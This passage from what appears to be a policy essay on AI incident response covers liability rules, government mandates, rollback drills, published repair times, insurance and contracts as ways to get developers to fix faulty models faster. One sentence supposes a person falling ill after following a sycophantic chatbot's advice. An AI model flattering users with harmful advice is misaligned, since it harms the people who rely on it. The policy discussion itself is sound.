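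The Product Liability Directive may do more to encourage readiness, because it treats software as a product and keeps the maker responsible after the day of sale. A developer can normally defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the fault with the knowledge available at the time, although countries may abolish this defence. But it can't escape liability for a defect caused by failing to supply a safety update if supplying one was within its control. So the developer of a hosted model has a fairly good defence for a fault that was unknowable at launch, unless it leaves the fault in place after discovery.

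But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, such as injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and destroyed personal data. Someone who became seriously ill after following a sycophantic chatbot's advice might have a case. Hugging Face would not, because it is a company, and neither would a person who only lost money to a scam. The directive makes developers bear more of the harm from some faults but not others.

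China's 2023 measures on generative AI already require providers to remove unlawful content promptly, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report the incident. The measures are mainly meant to control information rather than prevent catastrophic misuse, but they show that a government can require providers to fix a model as well as report what went wrong.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors should check. The standards could still require companies to test that they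 can withdraw or roll back a model.

### Do mandates buy speed or paperwork?

The best argument for a mandate is that it applies to rivals too. Without one, a developer that spends $30 million on readiness is at a disadvantage to competitors that spend nothing. A law is also harder to revise than a company policy. Before California's law took effect, Anthropic argued that the law would keep developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improved or competition grew. Two months after it took effect, Anthropic replaced its own policy with a less binding one, though it did so openly.

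OpenAI also wants national legislation. It argues that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and asks for independent assessments and clear rules on reporting incidents. The industry is divided, however. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed an Illinois safety bill that was opposed by a trade association whose members include Google and Meta. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, co-founded a political group that has raised more than $125 million and opposes "burdensome regulation", including liability and pre-release testing. OpenAI says it doesn't directly fund such groups.

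Some evidence indicates that laws change what companies write down. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. By May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each described their incident response in a document written to comply with the law. The companies might have done this anyway, but the timing suggests that the laws played a part.

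It is harder to show that anyone now fixes models faster. These laws may even discourage firm promises. California's law requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes, so a company that promises a 12-hour rollback and takes 13 hours may have broken the law. A promise only to fix incidents "as appropriate", like OpenAI's, is much safer. That may be one reason the most precise claims come from Z.ai, which has published no framework that a regulator could enforce.

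Lawmakers could avoid this by setting a deadline, but a single deadline would not suit every response. An account ban takes minutes, a classifier patch takes days, and removing a capability can take months. A company rushing to meet a deadline may also release a bad patch, as CrowdStrike did when it let urgent updates skip its careful release procedure. A deadline for *containing* the harm makes more sense than one for repairing the fault, because the developer can then use whichever restriction works soonest and take longer over the permanent fix.

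Small companies have a legitimate complaint about fixed costs. Keeping one person on duty around the clock, 168 hours a week, takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays. At $500,000 per employee, five people cost $2.5 million a year, which is 0.5% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 25% for one that takes in $10 million. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, argues that some large companies exaggerate extreme risks to get rules that shut out smaller competitors.

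Legislators can largely answer this objection by exempting small developers, as California did for its framework requirement. Anthropic (2026) has proposed national rules that would apply only to companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. But a small company can release a dangerous model too, particularly as training gets cheaper. Anthropic suggests that the threshold may eventually have to depend on what a model can do instead of the amount of computing used to train it.

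For now, a narrow mandate looks better than a broad one. The government could require each large developer to withdraw and restore a model in a timed test once a year, with an outsider watching. This would be much harder to satisfy with paperwork and would leave the company free to choose its own tools. The government would also learn before an emergency whether a 90-minute deadline was realistic.

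### Cheaper ways to get faster fixes

A company doesn't need a law to hold a drill. Suppose 50 employees spend two days on one, at $2,000 per person per day, for a total of $200,000. In the earlier example, the developer bears $600,000 of an incident's daily harm, so the drill pays for itself if it shortens one incident by eight hours. Unlike the whole package of preparations, the drill makes sense for the developer even without counting harm to others. If few companies hold such drills, lack of attention is a more likely reason than lack of money.

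Publishing repair times would also cost little. Anthropic's account of its three bugs in 2025 gave the dates when each began and when the company fixed it, and every developer could do the same for serious faults. Customers could then compare suppliers, and the published times would begin to supply the missing figures for T1 and p in the earlier formula. One company's openness might also put pressure on others. Anthropic's current policy commits it to a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better and Anthropic could adopt it for the same cost or less. A rival that published proof of a reliable 12-hour rollback might trigger that commitment.

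Published times are easy to manipulate, though. A company can start the clock when it confirms a fault instead of when the fault began, or declare a weak patch a success. It should publish several dates, including when the problem began, when someone first reported it and when the fix reached the last user, and later report whether the fault came back. A company with four serious incidents a year will have too few to compare fairly with a rival's. Regulators could combine the reports they receive under the EU's Code and publish typical repair times for each type of fault, without revealing how any jailbreak works.

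Companies can share the sensitive details privately. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the companies use the agreement. If it works, developers can use one company's incident as a test case before attackers try the same method on them. Developers outside the group, including the Chinese companies that publish many of the best open models, don't get these warnings.

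**Insurance** can make a developer notice the risks it already bears, but it can't make the developer pay for harm that the law leaves with the victims. An insurer could charge less to a developer that holds drills and keeps a fallback model, and it may inspect those preparations more strictly than the developer's own managers would. The discount is limited because the insurer pays only what the developer would have owed. In the example, preparation lowers that amount by about $15 million a year, so the insurer can't reduce the premium by much more than that, and the developer still lacks the other $15 million.

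Contracts have a similar limit, but large customers can use them straight away. A hospital or bank could require notice of a known safety fault within a fixed number of hours, a yearly test of the fallback model, and compensation if the developer knew of a fault and left it in place. The contract should also exempt justified withdrawals from downtime penalties. In the example, the developer would prepare willingly once it bore about 60% of the harm instead of 30%. Better contracts could cover part of that difference where the victims are customers, but only liability or regulation can cover it for everyone else.
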